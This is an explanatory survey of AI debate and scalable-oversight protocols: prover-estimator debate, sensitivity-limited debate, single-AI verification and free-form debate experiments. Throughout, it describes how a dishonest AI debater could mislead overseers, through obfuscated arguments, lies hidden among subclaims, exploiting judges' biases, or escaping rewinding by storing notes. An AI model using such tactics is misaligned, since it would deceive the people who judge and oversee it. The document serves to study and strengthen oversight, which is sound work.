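In the last round, Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high, and a person judges the remaining claim. If the claim depends on evidence from Alice, such as a line of her proof, that evidence comes from a copy of her that hasn't seen the debate. This prevents her from changing the evidence to suit the point in dispute, as OpenAI's cross-examination rule also does.

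Alice can score at three stages, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

- Before the first round, the protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random, using Bob's probability. Alice scores if the draw matches her answer.
- In each later round except the last, the protocol compares Bob's old estimate for the claim with the probability that his new estimates imply. Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
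- In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with the person's verdict in the same way.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor from one stage to the next.

### Two rounds with invented numbers

Suppose the question is whether at least two of three trials found that a drug works. All three did, and Alice says "yes". The stakes are 1/4 for the opening draw, 1/2 for the first round and 1 for the second. The numbers are invented.

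Bob lies and puts the chance of "yes" at 40%. The draw matches Alice's answer 40% of the time, so she gains 0.10 on average. If Bob had been honest, he would have said 100% and Alice would have gained 0.25.

In the first round, Alice says that 40% is too low and splits the claim into three subclaims, one for each trial. If Bob truthfully gives each trial 100%, he implies 100% for the main claim, 60 points above his earlier estimate, so Alice gains half of 0.60, or 0.30.

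Bob can also keep his estimates consistent. He gives a 40% chance that all three trials support the drug and a 60% chance that exactly two don't, with each pair equally likely. This implies 40% for the main claim, so Alice gains nothing in this round. But Bob has given each trial only a 60% chance of supporting the drug.

In the second round, Alice picks any trial and says 60% is too low. The judge reads that trial and finds that it supports the drug, so Alice gains 0.40.

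| Bob's strategy | Opening draw | First round | Second round | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lies, then tells the truth | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Lies consistently | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Bob does best by being honest, but only because the stakes rise. If every stage had a stake of 1, an honest Bob would lose 1 point and a consistent liar would lose only 0.80.

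### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose ten branches of a company report how much cash they hold, and the total doesn't match the bank balance. Both debaters know that exactly one figure is wrong, but not which one. Alice claims that all ten are right. In earlier recursive formats, Bob would have to name a branch, and he would be right one time in ten.

In one example of prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, gives a claim by Alice, the prover, a probability of 0%. When she splits it into ten subclaims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his 0% for the whole claim.

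Alice has to pick a branch and say whether Bob's 90% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero. With the same stakes as before, she would have gained 0.25 in the opening draw by admitting that the accounts were wrong.

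Bob wins by giving probabilities that accurately reflect his uncertainty. For example, a weather forecaster who can't tell which days will be wet, but knows that it rains on one day in ten, can forecast a 10% chance of rain every day. Nobody with the same information can expect to make money by betting against those odds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a set of estimates that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. In the proof, Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a calculation available to Alice would reveal a pattern in his errors, he adjusts his estimates to remove it. The maximum number of adjustments doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are.

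Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the correct answers. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him another way.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. If she had secretly altered one branch's figure, she could pick that branch, say that 90% was too high and gain 0.9. A reader asked about this case in response to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post explaining the protocol. Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things if Bob can see her reasoning. He agreed that the result fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.

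### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same defence against an honest argument. Even if all ten branches are right, he can say that one is probably wrong while his estimate for each is only slightly off. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, the protocol needs arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the subclaims contain small errors.

The 2025 version called this property (ε, ρ)-stability. If the estimates for the subclaims are off by less than ε, the estimate for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε. The current version, from July 2026, requires this bound for every ε and calls it ρ-stability.

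In symbols, z is the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and M is the rule that turns a list of answers into a conclusion. The list z′ is a random draw from Bob's estimates. The argument is ρ-stable at this step if, for every ε > 0,

P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε.

So ρ limits how much errors can grow between the subclaims and the conclusion. The smallest ρ that works equals the fractional block sensitivity of M at z, which measures how easily a few hidden errors among the subclaims can flip the conclusion.

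Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a survey of drug studies as an example of stability. Suppose 400 of 600 studies show that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Bob would have to overturn 100 of the 400 to leave a tie. If he spreads his doubt evenly, each of the 400 has a 1/4 chance of being overturned. Errors of 1/4 on the subclaims are therefore enough to flip the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4. With 6,000 studies split in the same proportion, ρ would still be 4.

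A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct is unstable. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong. He is off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, but his estimates imply that the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 1,000. Li and colleagues point out that the sensitivity of such an argument equals the number of claims it joins.

Repeatedly splitting the proof in half doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but it takes ten splits to reach a single step, and the error can double each time, so it can grow by a factor of 1,024.

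Software can be stable or unstable in the same way. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where. Alice does better if she supports her code with many tests, because the case for it then holds up even if Bob has doubts about each one.

### The correction of July 2026

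The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error. The preprint's definition of stability limited Bob's errors in estimating the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The current definition limits his errors about each subclaim on its own.

Bob's errors on individual trials can differ greatly from his errors on conditional estimates. Suppose he says there is a 10% chance that all three drug trials fail together and a 90% chance that none does. His estimate for each trial is only 10 points off. But he also implies that if the first trial fails, the second is certain to fail, and this conditional estimate is off by 100 points. A definition that allows only small conditional errors doesn't cover this strategy, although Bob can use it.

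Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version adds them as authors. This version also ties the stakes directly to stability by multiplying them by ρ at each stage. In the 2025 description, the factor only had to be greater than 2 and large enough for the size of error the argument could tolerate.

The current version also leaves out a theorem about when stable arguments exist. Under that theorem, Alice could make an argument stable by taking majority votes at each level, if the claims at the bottom had enough independent evidence. Engineers can build reliable circuits from unreliable parts in much the same way.

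The independence condition is hard to meet. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, gives the example of several pieces of evidence that rely on the same flawed source. Each looks as reliable as independent evidence when someone checks it alone, but they all fail together, so a majority vote among them adds nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving had also asked whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent. The current paper no longer has the theorem, so it gives examples of stable arguments but no general result about which questions have them.

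### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem assumes that Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up and that her argument is ρ-stable at every step. Under these assumptions, she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, however much computation he has. Here d is the number of rounds before the judge decides. In the drug example, ρ is 2 and d is 1, which gives the 0.25 in the table.

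The requirement that Alice know the answers prevents a loophole. Irving notes that mathematicians can rewrite a problem in a highly redundant code, which produces many separate pieces of evidence for the same answer. The rewritten argument would be stable, but Alice might be unable to work out any of the pieces.

The soundness theorem doesn't assume stability. For any strategy Alice chooses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. With the stakes from the drug example, an Alice who is right 80% of the time could average at most about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for one who is always right.

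Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports trials in which agents instead settled into degenerate strategies.

In every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a target the designer sets. For 95% accuracy, ε is 1%. The conditions on Alice's knowledge and on the stability of her arguments are strict. With ε at 1%, ρ at 2 and six rounds before the judge decides, each condition may fail on at most about one question in 12,800.

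This guarantee is an average over many questions and doesn't establish who is right in any one debate. An honest Bob can lose points on a question because Alice happens to pick the branch with the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe an average-case analysis is necessary but haven't proved it. Li and colleagues later gave a different protocol with a worst-case guarantee.

The theorems also assume the person's final verdict is correct. One reader imagined judges who consistently find gloomy claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this bias. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and left it to other work.

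### How much computation Bob needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computation as comparable to Alice's. They measure it by the size of a circuit that can query Alice's strategy at every gate. With q subclaims per round and questions of n bits, the circuit's size is at most a constant times q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η².

The factor 2^(3q) comes from the number of combinations Bob must assign probabilities to. It is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the protocol suits only arguments with a few subclaims per round. The error η must also be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or it hides the difference between an honest Alice and a dishonest one.

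Suppose there are ten subclaims in each of six rounds, ρ is 2 and the target is 95% accuracy. The formula then puts Bob's limit at about 6 × 10¹⁹, before counting the length of the question. The full argument has only a million claims at the bottom, so at this size the theorem gives no reason to expect debate to take less work than writing everything out. Debate compares more favorably as the argument gets deeper, because each extra level multiplies the full argument by ten and Bob's limit by only about four. A trained model might need far less than this limit, but we can't conclude that from the proof.

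Prover-estimator debate needs far fewer debates than earlier recursive debate to produce a useful training signal. In the earlier format, if Bob picks subclaims at random, he reaches the one false claim at the bottom about once in a million debates, so training would almost never reward him for finding it. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With a ρ of 2 and six rounds, that is about 64 debates.

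### Is stability needed only for usefulness?

Brown-Cohen and Irving write that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". For example, suppose that in the company accounts case all ten branches are right and Alice knows it, but Bob still gives the whole claim 0% and each branch 90%. Alice gains nothing in the opening draw or the first round. In the second round, she picks any branch, says that 90% is too low and gains 0.10.

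She has told the truth but earned less than half of the 0.25 that a stable argument would have guaranteed. With 1,000 branches, she would earn 0.001. Lying wouldn't help her either, because if she committed to saying the accounts were wrong, Bob could truthfully answer that they were right and hold her to about zero.

A designer who sees Alice's average score stay below the guaranteed level therefore knows not to rely on her answers. This is safer than a protocol that lets a dishonest debater win with an obfuscated argument, as long as the designer can safely go without an answer. But if the question is whether a bridge is about to collapse, failing to accept a correct "yes" can do as much harm as accepting a wrong "no".

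Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the post. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether these arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change in the next version. The July 2026 version still has the same title.

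Her main objection is that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, in which the judge can't tell some long honest arguments from dishonest ones. A protocol can easily achieve soundness alone by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also noted that the 2025 definition of stability ruled out proofs and other arguments in which errors accumulate. The 2026 definition allows them in principle, but the guaranteed score falls to 1/2,048 for a proof that takes ten halvings to check.

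Irving replied that he agreed. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views, since most people who knew about the problem probably hadn't realised that it affected only completeness. Both points seem right. In earlier recursive debate, a liar with an obfuscated argument could beat an honest opponent, and the new protocol removes that advantage without anyone having to recognise the obfuscation. But an honest expert whose only argument needs every step to be right is no better off than in 2020.

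Barnes sees two ways debate could still work. First, obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because most true answers also have a short, stable argument. She thought the debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol could detect when debaters understand a subject well enough to know where a flaw would be, as they do with the short proof in the RSA-2048 example but not with the search for factors.

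Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling precise and uncertain claims separately. Debaters would have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a machine can check them, and would use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would help with long proofs, but not with arguments like Barnes's in physics, which need many exact steps and are in ordinary language.

How often true answers have stable arguments is an empirical question, and Irving thinks debate experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect obfuscation. He wants more trials with people and datasets built to provoke obfuscation. Pfau proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could then present a different correct proof, and the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear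 what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

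## Debate that forbids oversensitive arguments

Prover-estimator debate allows an honest Alice to use an unstable argument, though she may earn a low score if it is the only one she has. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a stricter protocol in which Bob wins outright if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Three of the four researchers had corrected the prover-estimator theorem that summer, and the fourth is Brown-Cohen.

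Their example is an AI agent that has finished a research project in quantitative social science. A person reading the agent's paper could easily miss a bad decision, such as calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and reporting only the most surprising one. Suppose the paper relies on a statistical modelling assumption, which everyone agrees to accept if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it.

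### The rules

Before the debate, the designer fixes the number of rounds, d, and a limit on sensitivity, ρ. Alice answers the main question, and each round then has three steps.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers "yes" or "no" to every one. She loses if these answers don't imply the answer she has already given to the current claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in her answers. She loses if the result is above ρ.
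3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation. It becomes the topic of the next round, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave.

After the last round, a person answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer is the same, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Suppose only 49 of the 99 papers support the assumption, but Alice wants to claim a majority. She could say that 50 do and lie about just one paper, and Bob would probably miss the lie. But one error would overturn a majority that narrow, so she loses at step 2. To stay within the limit, she has to claim a comfortable majority, say 66 papers. She is then lying about 17 of the 66, and Bob has a 26% chance of picking one of those.

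### How Bob measures sensitivity

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims where reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. If she claims 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, because removing them leaves only 49.

Fractional block sensitivity comes from giving each sensitive block B a weight w(B). The weights can't be negative, and the weights of all the blocks that contain the same subclaim may add up to at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

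maximise Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B, subject to w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and the limits are simple sums. As *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes, restricting the weights to 0 and 1 gives an older measure, block sensitivity. Blocks then can't overlap, so 66 papers allow only three blocks of 17. Fractional weights let blocks overlap, which raises the total to 66/17, or about 3.9.

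Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second program with the same best value. Here the dual puts weights t(i) on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ t(i) over all subclaims i, subject to t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. In the example, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers gives every block of 17 a weight of exactly 1, and the total weight is again 66/17.

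Bob can use the first program to prove an objection by listing blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ. He uses the dual to choose a subclaim, picking each one with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. Any set of wrong answers that would reverse the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

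The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose a claim about a drug requires a genuine laboratory analysis and at least two positive trials out of three, and Alice says that all four subclaims are true. A false answer about the analysis would be enough to reverse the conclusion, but it would take two false answers about the trials. The dual therefore gives the analysis a weight of 1 and each trial 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob picks the analysis 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. If Alice is lying about the drug, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false answer. If he picked all four subclaims equally often, his chance would fall to 25% when only the analysis was fake.

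The table applies the calculation to 99 papers. The last column gives Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer when Alice's conclusion is false.

| Rule and Alice's claim | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 papers support it | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Majority, 66 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority, 60 support it | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
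| Majority, 50 support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 must support it, and all do | 1 | 99 | 1% |

If a conclusion needs n subclaims to be true and Alice says they all are, the sensitivity is n. If she instead says that the conclusion fails and names one false subclaim, the sensitivity falls to 1, because Bob only has to check that subclaim. Debaters may therefore always point out a specific mistake, however long the argument that contains it.

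For a majority vote, Bob can work out the weights by symmetry. An arbitrary rule over 99 subclaims may have too many sensitive blocks to list, so the rule should be simple or the number of subclaims small. Finding the weights is still easier than Bob's task in prover-estimator debate, where he has to give a probability for every combination of answers, of which there are 2⁹⁹ for 99 subclaims.

### Catching a false answer

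If Alice's first answer is false, she loses a run of the debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. The proof traces one wrong answer through the rounds.

1. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. If she has passed the check in step 1, her answers to the subclaims imply that wrong answer.
2. Correct answers to the same subclaims would imply the right one. The subclaims she answered wrongly therefore form a sensitive block.
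3. Bob's weights give this block at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. He therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, the next round also starts from a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, there is at least a 1/ρᵈ chance that the person is looking at a subclaim Alice got wrong.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching Alice if her answer is false. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. About 293 runs would catch a false answer 99% of the time, and a person has to give one answer per run. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, a person would have to give 99³, or 970,299, answers to check everything at the bottom level. Alice has to answer 297 subclaims in each run.

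Bob doesn't need to know or even suspect which answer is wrong. This makes the protocol useful against obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there are none in any of ten ranges. All ten subclaims must be true, so the sensitivity is 10 and she loses in the first round if ρ is 4. If she instead split the range in two each time, the sensitivity would be only 2 and she would pass the check. But after three rounds, the remaining range would still be far too long for a person to search, and the debate has to end on a question a person can answer.

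The calculation of 293 runs assumes that people never make mistakes. If they answer 1% of the final questions wrongly at random, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. The designer would therefore have to judge Alice by how often she loses. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs, and a dishonest one could keep her losses down to about 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes roughly 1,500 runs.

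The proof also assumes that correct answers to the subclaims settle the claim. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she might leave out papers that disagree with her, or rely on a literature in which journals rarely publish negative results. Li and colleagues require the agreed rule to reject any split that doesn't settle the claim, and people to be able to verify this easily. They don't include those checks in the number of human answers. For a question like "is this modelling assumption justified?", judging the split may be harder than judging any single paper.

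### How the guarantee improves on prover-estimator debate

The two protocols cover the same problems, since ρ limits the same quantity in both. But Bob's winning strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on Alice's, while in the new protocol he can calculate it from the argument presented, and it stays the same whatever Alice plans.

The new guarantee also holds for every question. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that a guarantee could hold only on average.

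Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This holds for Alice when the answer she defends is true and she has a suitable argument, because she then always wins. It is only approximately true for Bob, because if he knew which paper was unsound, he would do better in a single run by picking it than by choosing at random. Choosing at random comes close to the best possible result only after enough runs to make catching a lie almost certain.

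The theorem also doesn't require Bob to be a powerful AI system, since a short program could solve the linear program and make the random choice. Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that a second expert would expose the first one's mistakes. In this protocol, the protection comes from forcing Alice to make arguments that a random check can test.

### Honest arguments that lose

Suppose 60 of the 99 papers really support the modelling assumption. The sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5, so an honest Alice loses if ρ is 4. She can't win by saying "no" either, because she would have to give false answers about many papers and Bob would eventually pick one of those. A loss at step 2 therefore shows only that the argument wasn't robust enough, and isn't evidence for the opposite answer.

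The designer could raise ρ to 6. Honest Alice would then win, but catching a false answer with 99% probability over three rounds would take about 993 runs instead of 293. Allowing a majority of one in every round would take about 576,000 runs, which is not much better than checking all 970,299 subclaims.

Forbidding oversensitive arguments causes the most trouble for long proofs, because a proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. If Alice splits a 1,024-step proof in half each round, every round has a sensitivity of only 2, but she needs ten rounds and the chance of catching one false step falls to 1/1,024. A 99% chance of catching it would take about 4,700 runs, while a person could check every step with 1,024 answers. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out in 2020 have the same problem, since they also depend on many exact steps.

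Short lists of necessary conditions are still fine. A legal claim that requires four separate facts has a sensitivity of 4, which is no worse than that of a two-thirds majority. But the sensitivities of successive rounds multiply, so three rounds with four necessary conditions each reduce the chance of catching a lie to 1/64.

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when people have to make imprecise judgements, and think any argument that needs many such judgements to be exactly right deserves suspicion. This is persuasive for a conclusion based on many papers, but less so for an engineering argument in which every part of a machine has to work.

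### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate needs stable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that it does, as long as the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions. They make the task as easy as possible by combining an honest Bob and the judge into one checker. It sees the whole tree of subclaims in advance, may question Alice freely, and can choose each question for the human-judgement oracle after seeing the earlier answers.

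Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, and the checker queries the oracle about five of them. However it chooses the five, at least one of the 50 has at most a 10% chance of being chosen. In a second world where that paper is unsound and everything else is the same, Alice's claim is false, but she can say exactly what she said in the first. Unless the checker queries that paper, it gets the same information in both worlds and must give the same verdict. It therefore can't be right more than 55% of the time in both worlds.

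The general result works in the same way. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and there are d rounds, then for any checker that asks m questions, some change to the oracle's answers makes the main claim false but alters the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in every such world, the checker must therefore satisfy

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ.

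With ρ = 4, three rounds and 99% accuracy, this comes to at least 63 questions, while the protocol uses 293. The gap comes from requiring near certainty, and the ratio between the two numbers doesn't grow much as the argument gets deeper or more sensitive. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the limit applies to every tree of subclaims, not just the hardest ones.

The new limit is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which a person answers at most one question, because it applies to the total effort of checking and not to human time alone. It counts Bob's queries to the oracle together with the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob first has to work through the entire argument himself and predict what a person would say at every step.

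The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are different, and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. If all 99 subclaims depended on the same question, a single answer would settle them. Real questions are often related in less obvious ways, and an experienced reviewer may know which papers are likely to be unsound. The limit also applies only to checking a claim through a given tree, so it doesn't rule out a different argument for the same conclusion, such as a quick primality test instead of a search for factors.

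Li and colleagues conclude that new protocols will have to relax the assumption that human judgement is a black box if they are to handle more sensitive arguments. They doubt that anyone could read the code of a person's judgement, and suggest that debaters might instead exploit limits on what their opponents can compute. They don't have a protocol that does this.

### Checking one AI without an opponent

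A separate line of work removes the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic when nobody knows which AI systems to trust. But a single AI can't efficiently prove the result of every computation that consults a black box, because if the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check all of them.

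Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. One of their protocols has three steps.

1. The AI lists every question its computation asks and the answer to each. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change the list later without being caught.
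2. It proves with standard cryptographic tools that the answers on this list lead to the result it claims.
3. The verifier picks about 1/ε entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and asks the oracle the same questions.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the list must be wrong. With ε at 5%, checking 90 entries catches a false result about 99% of the time, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. This version relies on the AI being unable to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against an AI with unlimited computation, but the verifier's work then grows with the length of the list.

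Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer has the same weight. Equal weights work badly when some answers matter much more than others. If the drug claim depended on both a genuine laboratory analysis and a majority of 99 trials, a verifier who picked entries uniformly would check the analysis one time in 100. If Alice said that every subclaim was true, Bob would use his weights and check the analysis about one time in three.

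The single-prover method also requires the whole computation to be fixed at the start, and the AI has to answer every question in it. The same requirements make doubly-efficient debate impractical for deep arguments. In the October protocol, Alice works out only the subclaims along the path Bob chooses.

Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes but doesn't help much against an AI that chooses where to lie. Suppose a result needs 1,000 correct answers and nine people answer each question. The AI can still reverse the result by falsifying five of the 9,000 answers, all to the same question. That is a smaller fraction than the one in 1,000 it would have to falsify without redundancy.

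Another protocol in the same paper needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, but it assumes that a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle's answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small share of points, so comparing them at one random point will very likely expose a lie. A database can be rewritten in this form, but there is no known way to do the same for human judgement.

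*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) makes the method for robust computations more efficient by replacing its cryptography with rewinding. After the AI has worked out its list, the verifier saves the AI's state and restores it before each question. The AI then can't adapt one answer to the others, as with the saved copies in OpenAI's cross-examination rule. Rewinding fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't also reset.

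Guan and colleagues tested this with a classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle, as in the 2018 debate experiment. Their largest computation queried the oracle about 67 million times, while the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries across all sizes. The verifier became faster than running the computation once the computation required about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. So few checks were enough only because the computations were very robust. At the verifier's error rate of about one in a trillion, this few random checks work only if a false result requires roughly 30% of the oracle's answers to be wrong.

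Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose a way to handle sensitive arguments too. The oracle signs every answer with a digital signature that anyone can verify but only the oracle can produce. The AI then can't invent answers, so the verifier doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust computation. This relaxes the black-box assumption, because the AI can now prove that an answer came from the oracle.

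Signatures work well if the oracle is a database or a laboratory instrument that uses few resources per answer. A human oracle would have to answer and sign every question in the computation. For the tree with 970,299 subclaims at the bottom, signatures would greatly reduce the verifier's work without reducing the human expert's.

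## Free-form debate with human and language-model judges

Every guarantee so far depends on rules that narrow an argument to one small question. Most experiments have still used free text, even though OpenAI's team found in 2019 that dishonest debaters could use it to avoid the point. Debate fairly consistently helps judges who can't see a text that the debaters can see, but the results are mixed when judges can see everything.

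### The case for open dialogue

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a way to get reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. He worked on it with collaborators at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. He would accept many debates ending without an answer, as long as the answers the judge did give were right.

1. A human judge gets a question with two possible answers, and each debater has to defend one of them.
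2. The debaters and the judge talk freely.
3. Debaters back up their factual claims with evidence that the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.
4. The judge says how likely each answer is, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. If the judge is 75% confident in A, debater A gets a small reward and debater B a small penalty.

The judge should be highly confident only if a debater makes a fully satisfactory case. Even if debater A answers every objection and writes more clearly than B, the judge should stay at 50% if an important question remains open. A debater who dodges a question therefore can't win just by sounding better. This format relies on the judge's caution to protect against evasion, whereas OpenAI's later rules use recursion.

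Bowman acknowledged that a cautious judge makes the second debater partly redundant. If the judge accepts only complete arguments, one debater could supply them alone, as a mathematician does when submitting a proof. He still wanted a second debater, because without one the outcome would depend on the judge catching every false assumption.

An audience member asked Bowman why he didn't use something like peer review, where authors argue for what they believe and reviewers look for problems. He replied that nobody should assume a language model believes the side it chooses. He thought a criminal trial was a better comparison, since everyone's motives in a trial are somewhat suspect.

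The main drawback of free-form debate is that the judge has to understand the whole argument. If even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, Bowman said, "we're stuck". Free-form debate therefore can't handle answers that require going through an exponential number of cases. The 2018 game was meant for such answers, since its judge sees only one branch of the argument, but Bowman thought researchers still had to solve theoretical problems before anyone could use it.

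Most theory of debate relies on some version of factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into smaller ones. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski instead bases his defence of debate on Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome were terrible by our own values, someone could explain to us why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He also assumes that misleading defeaters have defeaters too, so there is always a way to explain what is wrong with a bad argument.

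In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that the person's friend Sally would take the kitten and the health-conscious colleagues would barely touch the doughnuts. The second concedes, and nobody had to split the question into subclaims whose answers settle it.

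The judge scores each turn separately. A debater gains one point for defeating the previous argument, loses two if the next reply defeats theirs, and loses none for conceding. An objection is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to convince the judge as to be defeated by the next reply. So if lies are much easier to refute than true statements, debaters should object to lies and concede to the truth.

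Demski later admitted that he had given little argument for this scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. A reader also pointed out that one could rewrite his argument as a decomposition, with subquestions such as "what is the best objection to this answer?" The judge then has to trust that the debaters found the best objection.

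Obfuscated arguments are a harder case for Demski's view. A bad argument may have a defeater that neither debater can find, and then the assumption is true but doesn't help.

Even if his assumptions hold, Demski expects this kind of debate to work only for questions roughly in NP, where a judge can check the evidence for an answer directly. The extra rounds protect a fallible judge from being misled, but they don't let the judge settle arguments too large to check. Bowman conceded much the same limit.

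### When the judge can't see the text

Bowman's group tested open debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Someone who skims a story for a minute usually can't answer the questions. The debaters had the full story, while the judge saw only the short excerpts they quoted.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people in every role because language models at the time could barely do the task. They hired many of the debaters from New York University's competitive debating team, who came in for several hours a week over several months. In the later stages, judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time with debate, roughly ten percentage points more than with a single consultant.

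Debate transcripts were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancy transcripts. A judge who hears only one side has to ask many more questions to find out what that side has left out.

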